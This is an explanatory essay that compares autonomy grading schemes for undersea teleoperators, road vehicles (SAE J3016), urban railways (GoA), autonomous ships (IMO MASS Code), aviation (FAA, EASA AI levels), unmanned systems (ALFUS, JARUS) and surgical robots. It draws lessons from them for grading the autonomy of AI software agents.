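# What autonomy scales in rail, shipping, aviation, unmanned systems and surgery can teach about grading AI agents

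## What does an autonomy grade measure?

An autonomy grade, or level, shows how far a system acts without a person, usually as a single number on a scale. Such scales exist for trains, ships, aircraft, unmanned vehicles, surgical robots and cars. Engineers design to the grade, regulators attach rules to it, and buyers take it to describe how much they will still have to do themselves.

Interest in grading autonomy has spread to software agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools to reach a goal that a user sets. The tools may be a web browser, a code editor or an email account, and the work ranges from fixing a reported bug to shopping online. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the main reasons for grading them. When an agent acts alone, it is harder to foresee the harm it may do and to trace who is responsible for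 it. The harm may be immediate, such as a leak of private information, or gradual, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. A grade would let developers choose a degree of autonomy deliberately and tell others what they chose.

Most autonomy scales for software agents copy the levels for road vehicles. But such numbered levels are older than automated cars and go back at least to work on undersea machines in the 1970s.

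### Ten levels, then four stages

Engineers of that decade wanted to work at depths where divers risked their lives. A remotely operated vehicle with cameras and a mechanical arm could go there, but it was clumsy, especially in turbid water or when signals were delayed. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off underwater jobs alone. Supervisory control was a compromise in which a computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watches and steps in only when needed. With one experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, then start the whole sequence with one button. The operator could take back direct control immediately by pulling on the control stick.

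Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed this field and looked at the operator's job as a function of, among other things, the degree of automation. Their list of ten degrees starts with a person who does everything and ends with a computer that acts as it sees fit. The middle of the list is the instructive part:

- Level 5: the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the person approves.
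- Level 6: the computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
- Level 7: the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did.

Suppose a computer proposes closing a valve while the operator is away. At Level 5, the valve stays open because the operator has not approved the action. At Level 6, it closes because the operator has not objected. At Level 7, it closes whether or not the operator objects. The computer and the valve could be identical in all three cases, but the levels differ in who has the final say and when the operator finds out.

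A scale of this sort grades a job as a whole, so it has no good place for a system that does some parts alone and leaves others entirely to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent, and the split was meant to help them choose which functions to automate and how far. The choice matters because automation, in their account, changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new coordination work.

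Grading each function separately (function-level grading) gives a profile instead of a single number. For example, a software agent might read and sort a whole inbox unaided and draft the replies, but be unable to send one until its user clicks a button. It would rate high on reading and sorting, somewhere in the middle on deciding, and low on acting. Another agent might send replies freely but see only the messages that its user forwards. There is no sensible way to say which agent is more autonomous overall, so comparing them by a single number would be arbitrary.

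### The levels for road vehicles

SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, nevertheless returned to a single number in *J3016* (2021), *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, first published in January 2014. SAE wanted the document to serve law, the media and public debate as well as engineering, which may explain why a short scale appealed to it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) collaborated on the 2021 edition, and the joint text, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is technically equivalent to *J3016*. Both bodies use the term "driving automation" and list the more common "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated.

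The scheme relies mainly on four terms. The *dynamic driving task* is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, so choosing to go to the airport is not part of the task, even for a Level 5 car.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the conditions a feature's makers designed it for. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives the examples of a traffic jam on a freeway and a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

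*Fallback* is the response when something relevant to the driving breaks, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. ISO and SAE International treat driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can perform the whole driving task may still be unable to perform the fallback.

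Behind this vocabulary are four things that an autonomy scale can grade, and they will serve as the yardstick for every scale from here on. The *task* is the set of functions that the system performs. The *human role* is what a person must do while the system works: operate, approve, monitor or stand by. The *fallback duty* is the duty to act when the system fails or leaves its ODD, and the question is who bears it. The *environment* is the set of conditions in which the grade holds. Sheridan and Verplank's list grades the human role and hardly touches the other three. The road levels combine all four:

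| Level | Task of the system | Human role | Fallback duty | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | None on a sustained basis | Drive | Driver | No ODD |
| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | Steering and speed | Monitor the road and supervise | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | Whole dynamic driving task | Stand by to take over | Standby user | Limited |
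| 4, high | Whole dynamic driving task | None within the ODD | System | Limited |
| 5, full | Whole dynamic driving task | None | System | Unlimited |

The levels describe features, not vehicles. The same car may run at Level 2 on an ordinary road and at Level 3 in a traffic jam, depending on which feature the driver has engaged. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't take over any of the driving on a sustained basis.

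### What changes at each step

Up to Level 2, the automation takes on more of the task at each level, but the person is still driving. A Level 2 feature may both steer and hold a speed, using limited detection, but the person has to watch the road and respond to whatever the feature misses. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the test as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

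That expectation ends at Level 3. The system now performs all of the detection and response, so the human role changes from monitoring to standing by, but the human keeps the fallback duty. In an example from ISO and SAE International, a Level 3 feature drives through a freeway traffic jam until it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. It issues a request to intervene, and the person takes the wheel and drives around the wreck. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request, to give the person time to take over. The person may also have to act without a message on a screen. If a tyre bursts, for example, they should feel that the car is handling badly and take over.

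The task column is the same for Levels 3 and 4. A car could drive the same stretch of freeway in the same way and rank one level higher because the system is responsible for the fallback. If a Level 4 vehicle has a failure in a city centre, it turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help without anyone inside having to do anything.

Whether a driving system is Level 3 or Level 4 depends on whether its design ever relies on a person to take over, not on how often people do. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself in every case within its ODD that calls for one. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves when there is an empty shoulder beside the road, but they remain at Level 3 if they cannot reach a minimal risk condition in all such cases. A last resort that stops the vehicle in its lane when the standby user never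 responds does not raise the level, because ISO and SAE International count it as a function of the vehicle and not of the driving system. A Level 4 car keeps its level even if it lets a passenger take over when this is safe. Its makers may also rule out human takeover altogether to reduce the risk of a crash.

The last step, from Level 4 to Level 5, changes only the environment.

A rise of one level can thus mean that the machine does more work, takes over a duty from a person, or operates in a larger territory, and the number does not show which. Levels can also mislead when people compare systems. A Level 4 shuttle on a closed campus outranks a Level 3 car on a public freeway, though the shuttle may well have the easier job. *Driving Automation Definitions* addresses this by giving the level and the ODD together, as a developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do. Some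 critics would go further and drop the levels.

The 2021 revision also added terms for remote assistance and remote driving. The chair of the drafting committee, interviewed in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), counted this among the more important changes. The terms help describe the human role, because someone in an operations centre may still be assisting or driving a car with nobody at the wheel. The chair wanted to keep J3016 as general as a constitution and leave narrower definitions to other task forces.

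The levels set out above come from the April 2021 edition, which may no longer be the latest. ISO/SAE began work on a successor to the joint text, under the same title, in August 2023. A reseller of standards lists a new edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026 and 52 pages long, up from 41. The reseller posted the entry before that date, so it is stronger evidence that the edition was planned than that it has been published. The listing's summary keeps Levels 0 to 5 but describes Level 5 in terms of human ability, as automated driving in all the conditions in which humans can drive.

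### Capability and actual use

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. Autonomy is easily confused with skill, but a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. Feng and colleagues stress that the level of autonomy is a choice. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that is asked to research the economic effects of generative AI, keeping the model, tools and request the same and varying only what the user has to do.

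Autonomy is not fully separable from capability, however. A developer can reduce a capable system's autonomy at will, but giving a weak system more autonomy does not make it competent. Level 4 on the road scale, for example, requires a system to be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Feng and colleagues note that a less capable agent can work alone if its tasks are simple and well scoped, which on the road scale means a narrow ODD. Capability therefore seems to limit how much autonomy a developer can responsibly grant, and that limit depends on the environment.

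Permitted autonomy, what a system is allowed to do without a person, can also differ from realised autonomy, what it in fact does without a person's help. SAE International's levels for road vehicles define each role as the one the design expects, whatever people actually do. In SAE's example, a driver uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a distance from the car ahead, and stops watching the road. That person is still the driver and the feature is still at Level 1. Realised autonomy can also be lower than permitted autonomy, as when a company allows a software agent to send email on its own but the employee who uses it reads and corrects every message first. The company would learn this only by looking at how the employee works.

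## What do the rail and ship scales grade?

Driverless trains are much older than driverless cars. Metros began to run automatically in the 1980s, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Railways have their own scale, the Grades of Automation (GoA), which runs from 0 to 4. The rail grades are based on a list of twelve functions, whereas the road levels treat driving as one task. Shipping has moved further from using a single number, since its regulators drew up four degrees of autonomy in 2018 but left them out of the code for autonomous ships that they adopted in 2026.

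### Twelve functions and five grades

The rail grades appear in two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards for urban railways. IEC 62267, *Automated urban guided transport – Safety requirements* (IEC, 2009), covers trains that run without a driver. IEC 62290-1, published in its third edition as IEC (2025), covers the systems that control and manage urban lines. The table below condenses the one in IEC 62267, using the unmodified text that Slovenia's standards institute issued (SIST, 2010).

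| Function | GoA0, on-sight | GoA1, non-automated | GoA2, semi-automated | GoA3, driverless | GoA4, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe movement: route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe movement: distance between trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe movement: speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
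| Driving: acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Supervising the track: obstacles and people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Supervising passenger transfer: doors, gaps, safe departure | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Operating the train: starting and ending service, checking its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
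| Emergencies: diagnostics, fire, derailment, evacuation | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

At GoA0 the driver watches the track and stops in time for anything on it, as a street tram driver does. The IEC calls GoA1 "non-automated", although the system already sets the route and keeps trains apart. The driver still accelerates and brakes. At GoA2 the system does that too, while the driver still watches for obstacles, handles the doors and deals with emergencies. GoA3 trains have an attendant on board but no driver, and GoA4 trains need no staff on board.

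In the table, "system" means that a technical system performs the function. "Staff" means that staff are responsible for it, though a note to the table allows a technical system to do the work even then. For example, a GoA2 train could have a camera that spots fallen trees and warns the driver, and it would still be GoA2 because the driver would remain responsible for watching the track. A line's grade therefore gives only its minimum level of automation.

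At the top grade, GoA4, the train is unattended, but people in the control centre still monitor the railway. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) summarises GoA4 as the automation of all driving, track supervision, passenger transfer and emergency functions, but the table in IEC 62267 assigns emergencies to the system, to staff in the operations control centre, or to both. The standard also has rules for rescuing passengers and removing stranded trains.

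Of the four things a scale can grade, GoA covers the task in most detail. The human role is more or less whatever part of the task remains, and *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes the grades as a distribution of responsibility. The emergency row covers part of the fallback duty, but nothing in the table covers the environment.

A single number works better for trains than it did for the two inbox agents in the previous section, because the system takes over functions in a fixed order. If each of the twelve functions could belong to either staff or the system, there would be 4,096 possible profiles. The scale names five, with some variation at GoA3 in who looks after the doors and the platform edge. Anyone told that a line is GoA2 knows that the system controls the speed and a person is responsible for watching the track. The scale has no grade for a train that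 watches for obstacles unaided while a person drives.

### Closed and open tracks

The rail scale can omit the environment because IEC 62267 applies to trains on an exclusive guideway, meaning a track reserved for the system. The standard excludes intercity and main-line services unless the transport authority specifically requires otherwise. Its safeguards include barriers along the track, intrusion detectors, enclosed platforms and doors at the platform ends. It also provides for level crossings, so an exclusive guideway is not always sealed.

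Some of these safeguards do work that a driver would otherwise do. Barriers and platform doors, for example, can prevent collisions by keeping people off the track, whereas a driver has to see the person and brake. IEC 62267 allows for this, since it describes the driver's functions as passing to "automated functions or other safeguards". A metro could therefore reach GoA4 with little ability to recognise a person on the rails, which would be sensible on a well-enclosed line.

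Operators also want the higher grades on main lines, partly to increase capacity. Plans described in the *White Paper* would raise traffic on the RER E commuter line in Paris from 16 to 22 trains an hour. But main lines are open to trees, animals and trespassers. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) describes objects in the track area ranging from natural objects and metal parts to living beings. According to *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents images for training detection systems, monitoring the danger zone ahead is the driver's hardest task to automate and hinders the move to GoA3 and GoA4 on main lines. The paper contrasts main lines with automated metros such as Nuremberg's. Moving from GoA2 to GoA3 may be largely a matter of building barriers on a metro, but the same one-grade step on a main line requires a machine that can detect obstacles.

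The list of functions also has gaps on an open line, such as reading signals. IEC 62290-1 assumes continuous data transmission and continuous supervision of train movements, so the trains it covers don't need to read signals beside the track, as many main-line drivers must. A yellow signal typically warns drivers that the next one is red, and they must start braking early because trains take so long to stop. *FRSign* (2020), a collection of images of railway signals, argues that an autonomous train would have to prove that it can read them safely in all conditions. Another gap is detecting a collision after it happens. A driver may hear or feel that the train has hit something, but a driverless train needs an impact detector. The table has rows for preventing collisions but none specifically for detecting them.

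Main lines also have more users. In Europe, many freight and passenger operators share the same tracks, as JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute, points out. A driverless train might follow one with a driver, or cross into a section with different equipment. The operational principles for automatic trains from the EU's railway agency, ERA (2024), include interoperability with different grades and between neighbouring stretches of equipped track. On a shared network it matters whether a grade refers to the train or the line, whereas on a metro it can describe both together.

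*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* reports a Chinese proposal to fill this gap by subdividing GoA3 and GoA4. The proposal borrows the dynamic driving task and the operational design domain from the road standard, so a railway would have to state where its trains can drive themselves. European law instead takes the environment into account at approval. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) explains that a human driver can serve as the benchmark for a driverless system, provided that the two work under similar operational and environmental conditions.

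ERA (2022), a paper on the EU agency's website, questions whether main-line automation will follow the order in the table. It predicts that people and machines will collaborate, rather than tasks transferring linearly from one to the other. If that is right, adding an ODD would not be enough to make the grades fit main lines, because automation there would not follow the fixed order that makes a single number useful.

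### The four degrees for ships

In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, was reviewing its own rules to find out which of them would obstruct ships with little or no crew. It needed categories for the review and devised four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1, automated processes and decision support | Crew on board, with some operations automated and at times unsupervised | Yes, ready to take control |
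| 2, remotely controlled with seafarers on board | People at another location | Yes, available to take control |
| 3, remotely controlled without seafarers on board | People at another location | No |
| 4, fully autonomous | The ship's own operating system | Not specified |

These degrees grade both where the people are and whether a person or a machine makes the decisions. Control moves ashore between Degrees 1 and 2, and the crew leaves the ship between Degrees 2 and 3. Neither step requires the ship to make more decisions itself, and only Degree 4 is defined by a machine making the decisions.

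A ship at a higher degree can therefore have less autonomy in the sense used here. If someone in an office steers a crewless ship by joystick and makes every decision, that ship is at Degree 3. Another ship detects traffic and changes course by itself while an officer stands on the bridge, ready to take over. Having that officer aboard seems to put the ship at Degree 1, even though its computer decides far more than the first ship's does. One could also argue for Degree 4, because the system determines its own actions.

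The mixture was reasonable for a review of legislation, because many maritime rules assume that somebody is on board. A lawyer therefore needs to know whether the ship is empty, regardless of who or what is steering. IMO also recognised that a ship might operate at more than one degree during a voyage. This covers changes over time, but it helps less when two functions on the same ship work differently at the same moment.

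### Functions and modes in the MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee took another approach in May 2026, when it adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), or MASS Code. The Code applies to cargo ships and is voluntary for now. It contains no numbered degrees or levels of autonomy. It comes closest when it defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", but it does not divide that range into steps.

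The word "autonomous" applies to equipment or processes that their makers have designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. IMO's announcement of the Code, IMO (2026), *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, uses the word for the whole ship, which loses the distinction between a ship and its equipment or processes.

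A "control action" can be any of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, from acquiring information to implementing an action. Any one of them is enough for a system to count as autonomous, so the label could cover both a system that only keeps a lookout and one that also steers around other ships. The label therefore needs a fuller description to go with it.

Paragraph 4.22 supplies the main term. A *mode of operation* is the condition under which a ship's functions operate: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. The two questions that the 2018 degrees combined are both still there, but each now has its own answer. Paragraph 8.6 requires the description of a mode to identify:

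- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
- which people or software perform them;
- who or what supervises them, and how;
- whether those people or that software are on board or elsewhere;
- which other systems and staff take part.

The description goes into the *concept of operations*, a document that sets out the ship's characteristics. Paragraph 8.6 also allows the mode to change from one phase of a voyage to the next if the document gives the criteria and procedures for the change.

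Functions can be narrow. Navigation has four sub-functions: planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Each can be autonomous or remotely operated, and its requirements apply only if it is one or the other. If the crew can also keep any of the four, there are 81 possible arrangements for navigation alone. Unlike the rail functions, these sub-functions have no fixed order of automation, so a short scale would have to group very different ships together.

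The Code also records the environment at two levels. Each autonomous or remotely operated system has its own operational design domain, which covers geography, weather and internal events such as failed components. The ship as a whole has an *operational envelope*, which describes its capabilities and limitations, including where it may sail and in what traffic. The envelope determines when the ship must enter a fallback state.

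The Code sets limits on the human role that hold in every mode. A human master is always responsible for the ship and must have the means to intervene. Crew members and remote operators who manage the ship's operations should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions. These rules exclude Sheridan and Verplank's top level, where the computer acts at its own discretion. The limit on voyage planning is tighter. A navigation system may draw up the plan but cannot use it until the master approves it, which corresponds roughly to their Level 5.

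### One voyage in three modes

IMO's model record for a ship has a table for each voyage phase, with columns for the function, its mode, who performs it and who supervises it. A table for an imaginary cargo ship with a small crew could look like this. The example adds "By crew" as a mode, because paragraph 4.22 names only autonomous and remote operation and leaves conventional work to the ordinary rules.

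| Phase | Function | Mode | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Collision avoidance | Autonomous | Navigation system, on board | Officer, on the bridge |
| Open sea | Running the engine | Remotely operated | Engineer, ashore | Master, on board |
| Open sea | Checking the cargo | By crew | Deck crew, on board | Master, on board |
| Port approach | Collision avoidance | By crew | Officer, on the bridge | Master, on board |
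| Port approach | Running the engine | Remotely operated | Engineer, ashore | Master, on board |
| Port approach | Checking the cargo | By crew | Deck crew, on board | Master, on board |

In the open sea, the ship has three functions in three modes at once, so it would be hard to assign it a single 2018 degree. The crew on board and ready to take control suggests Degree 1, the engineer ashore suggests Degree 2, and the navigation system on its own would fit Degree 4.

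As the ship nears port, only collision avoidance is handed over. The officer takes over the navigation when a criterion is met, for example more than five ships within six nautical miles, and the engineer ashore carries on as before. The concept of operations has to state this criterion. The Code's model document gives a traffic limit of this form as an example but leaves the number open.

Now suppose the ship anchors outside the port and everyone on board leaves. The master had to be on the ship as long as anyone else was, but may now command it from a remote operations centre. The engineer can keep running the same engine from the same desk, but the mode has changed because no one is on board. Someone also has to find another way to check the cargo.

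## What do the aviation, unmanned and surgical scales grade?

Crewed aircraft have no single autonomy scale like the road levels or the rail grades, although airliners have flown on autopilot for decades and some can land themselves under approvals specific to automatic landing. Aviation also lacks standard terminology for automation, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's policy document *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025).

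The FAA proposes to grade tasks instead, because designers automate particular tasks and not the aircraft as a whole. It puts the automation of each task into one of four categories:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
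| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The last step on the FAA's scale removes the pilot's manual control. Two fuel-management systems could run the same software without supervision, and only the one with no manual control would be autonomous. A Level 4 car, by contrast, keeps its level even if a passenger can take over. The FAA's test is stricter because nobody can step in for autonomous automation, so it has to handle every condition it could meet, while alternative automation can leave some conditions to the pilot.

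One aircraft can have tasks in all four categories. Grading each task is more precise than giving the whole aircraft a single label, but it can hide problems that come from combining them. A pilot who can supervise any one of ten automated tasks may still lose track when supervising all ten. The FAA warns that the combined complexity can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what the systems will do early enough to intervene.

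### EASA's AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses numbered levels only for AI. Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning and sets the detailed boundaries between the levels. A conventional autopilot has no AI level, even if it flies the same landing approach as a system built on a neural network.

Two newer documents extend the scheme, though neither was final by September 2026. The first, NPA 2025-07, is a formal rule proposal from November 2025 that applies to systems that assist people or work with them. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA had not yet answered the public comments on it when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on its progress. The second is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June 2026. According to EASA (2026),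 it adds advanced automation, where the user may be far away or absent, and more techniques, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four broad levels, including a Level 0 that Issue 02 did not have. The table combines these levels with the sub-levels of Issue 02. "Authority" here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

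| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0, non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct user |
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps the user take in or analyse information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user choose what to do | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full |
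| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, but the user can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically with nobody overseeing it | No user |

The step from 0 to 1A depends only on whether a person deals with the AI directly, as mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, explains. At 1B, the AI starts to suggest what to do. A display that predicts where another aircraft will be in two minutes is at 1A, while a system that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot can accept or change, is at 1B.

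At Level 2A, the AI also carries out the action. For example, it may prepare the aircraft for landing after the pilot decides to land. It may even decide to continue an automatic landing, as long as the pilot can overrule it and go around. The boundary between Levels 1 and 2A is less clear than it looks in the table. Issue 02 reserves all actions at Level 1 for the user in one place, but elsewhere it allows some automatic action at that level and calls this irrelevant to the classification. EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level.

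At Levels 2A and 2B, the user can intervene in every action. At 2A the user can also cross-check every decision, while a 2B system makes some decisions relatively independently. EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares the pilot's goals, communicates in ordinary language and helps to redistribute tasks during the flight. In Issue 02, EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", but the FAA advises against the words "teaming" and "assistant" because treating automation as a person can give pilots a false idea of what it can do.

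At 3A the user no longer has to be able to intervene in everything. They may override the system when safety requires it, usually in response to an alert. For example, someone overseeing a fleet of drones could end the flight of one that reports a fault. At 3B no one has this role. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 also describes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system replaces the human overseer. This is meant to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, though it is debatable whether a second machine can provide that.

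EASA built this scheme on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, but it replaces their profile with a single level, the highest that any of the system's tasks reaches. A cockpit system that displays the weather (1A), suggests airports for a diversion (1B) and prepares the aircraft for landing (2A) would be a 2A system for the whole flight, even while it only displays the weather. EASA uses the level, along with the harm that a failure could do, to set how much evidence an applicant must produce, so it makes sense to grade the most demanding use. However, the level would be a poor guide to what the system is doing at any given moment.

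The level depends on where the applicant draws the boundaries of a task, so applicants also have to avoid dividing the system too finely. A neural network that sharpens a camera image might look like 3B on its own, because it processes every frame with nobody checking, but it is 1A as part of helping a pilot see the runway.

EASA's levels don't include the conditions of use, so a system for clear days and a system for fog can both be 2A. EASA asks for the conditions separately, in a concept of operations much like the one for ships. This covers geography and weather, and it should include scenarios in which the AI performs worse than expected.

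### Three axes for unmanned systems

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), grades more than a system's independence from people. It explains why with the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but is not highly autonomous. NIST meant the framework for all unmanned systems on land, at sea and in the air, and developed it with military and civilian specialists in workshops that began in 2003.

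ALFUS has three axes:

- *Mission complexity* rises with tight deadlines, precise movements, the need to work with others, and missing information.
- *Environmental complexity* rises with rough terrain, bad weather, obstacles and radio interference. Aids such as GPS reduce it.
- *Human independence* rises as the system does more of its own sensing, planning and deciding.

The score on each axis is a weighted average of narrower measurements, such as the share of a mission that the onboard computers plan and carry out. NIST uses "autonomy level" only for the human independence axis and treats the other two axes as context for it. The participants originally called the whole concept "levels of autonomy" but renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

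Take an invented mission. After a storm, a drone inspects a power line in a mountain valley. It has to hover close to the cables in gusting wind, and the valley walls block some of the GPS signal. The operator draws the route and approves each close approach, while the drone steers and keeps its distance from the wires. If every measurement runs from 0 to 10 and counts equally, the scores might be:

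| Axis | Measurements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Precision 7, time pressure 5, cooperation 1, missing information 7 | 5 |
| Environmental complexity | Terrain and wires 9, wind 8, radio interference 8, poor GPS 7 | 8 |
| Human independence | Sensing 5, flying 5, planning 1, deciding 1 | 3 |

The average of the three scores is 5.3. A second drone that photographs a flat wheat field every morning with no operator might score 4 for its mission, 2 for its environment and 10 for human independence, which also averages 5.3. A buyer who saw only the average would think the two drones were equal, even though the first does a hard job with a lot of help and the second does an easy job alone.

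The mistake could be dangerous. NIST suggests that the risk of a mission grows with the gap, on any axis, between what the mission requires and what the system can do. If someone sent the wheat drone into the valley, it would fall short by 1 point on the mission axis and 6 on the environment axis, but it would have 7 points more independence than the job needs. The surplus cancels the shortfall in the average, so the drone appears to be a perfect match, even though being able to fly without an operator doesn't help it avoid cables in a gale.

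Changing the weights wouldn't solve the problem, because whoever sets them decides which drone comes out as more capable. If the environment counts double, the power-line drone leads by 6 to 4.5. If human independence counts double, the wheat drone leads by 6.5 to 4.75. NIST allows for a single index but calls it "probably an over-simplified index", which seems too mild. Each axis score loses information in the same way, though less of it. The power-line drone's 3 for human independence doesn't show that it flies fairly well by itself but plans almost nothing.

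NIST left open how to measure the abilities that make a system independent of people. The axes also overlap. Requiring a mission to run without an operator can make it more complex, so one feature may count twice.

Still, ALFUS accounts for the operating environment better than the road levels do. The road table lists the ODD as "Limited" for both a closed campus and a busy freeway, while ALFUS would give them different difficulty scores. But ALFUS has no axis for the fallback duty, so the power-line drone's scores do not show whether the drone or its operator must act if the GPS signal disappears beside a cable.

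### The JARUS levels for drones

Drone regulators have a scale closer to the road levels. They cooperate in a group called the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), whose method for assessing automation appears in Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems). They grade individual functions and assess what the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulators do at each level. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, a summary of the method, illustrates the levels with the control of a drone's airspeed:

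| Level | Human role | Airspeed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | Does everything | The pilot works the throttle without an airspeed reading |
| 1, assisted operation | Does the task with some help | The system shows the airspeed and its limits |
| 2, task reduction | Leads, but shares control | The pilot chooses the airspeed and the system works the throttle |
| 3, supervised automation | Monitors continuously and can intervene | The system chooses the airspeed under supervision |
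| 4, manage by exception | Need not monitor, but must be available | The system chooses the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it crosses a set limit |
| 5, full automation | Does not monitor or normally intervene | The system controls airspeed for the whole flight |

The JARUS scale for drones runs from 0 to 5, like the scale for cars, but its levels mean different things. At JARUS Level 4, a person must be available to respond to an alert. A car needs someone on standby at Level 3 but not at Level 4. Similarly, continuous monitoring by a person is Level 3 for a drone and Level 2 for a car.

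The human role at Level 5 is closer to the one in the FAA's autonomous category than to the one in a Level 5 car. Without special authorisation, nobody can intervene in real time, because intervention is impractical or the designers have ruled it out. But a Level 5 function on a drone may have a narrow ODD. EU Drone Port expects such functions to need either advanced technology, such as AI, or strict limits on where they operate. A system with those limits would be at Level 4 on the road scale.

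Because the levels apply to functions, one flight can involve several levels. A drone following a walking person has to detect the person, control its flight and avoid obstacles, and each of these functions may be at a different level. The power-line drone might be at Level 3 for airspeed and at Level 0 for route planning, which its operator does by hand.

Each function's level applies within a stated ODD, so the environment is recorded beside the level but, unlike in ALFUS, is not scored for difficulty. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) partly makes up for this by considering the automation level together with the operation's risk and the technology's robustness. On that approach, full automation over an empty field could be easier to justify than supervised automation over a crowd.

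### Six levels for medical robots

In surgery, the environment is a patient. Yang and colleagues (2017), writing in the journal *Science Robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. They had prosthetic limbs in mind as well as surgical machines, but the levels are easiest to follow in an operating theatre:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Controls every movement |
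| 1, robot assistance | Guides or steadies the movement | Keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task | Starts the task, monitors it and intervenes as needed |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies for a task and performs the chosen one | Selects or approves the strategy |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

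The surgeon's role changes most visibly between Levels 1 and 2. To close a cut in the bowel at Level 1, the surgeon guides the needle throughout, though the robot may keep it away from a nearby artery. At Level 2, the surgeon marks where the stitches should go, and the robot sews them. Yang and colleagues describe this as a change from continuous to discrete control. The surgeon now supervises, much like the operator who started an undersea arm with one button.

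At Level 3, the robot plans where to place the stitches and waits for approval, as at Level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's list. At Level 4, it could also make the medical judgement that the tissue is too damaged to stitch and that a piece of bowel must be removed. Yang and colleagues compare this robot to a trainee who operates under a senior surgeon.

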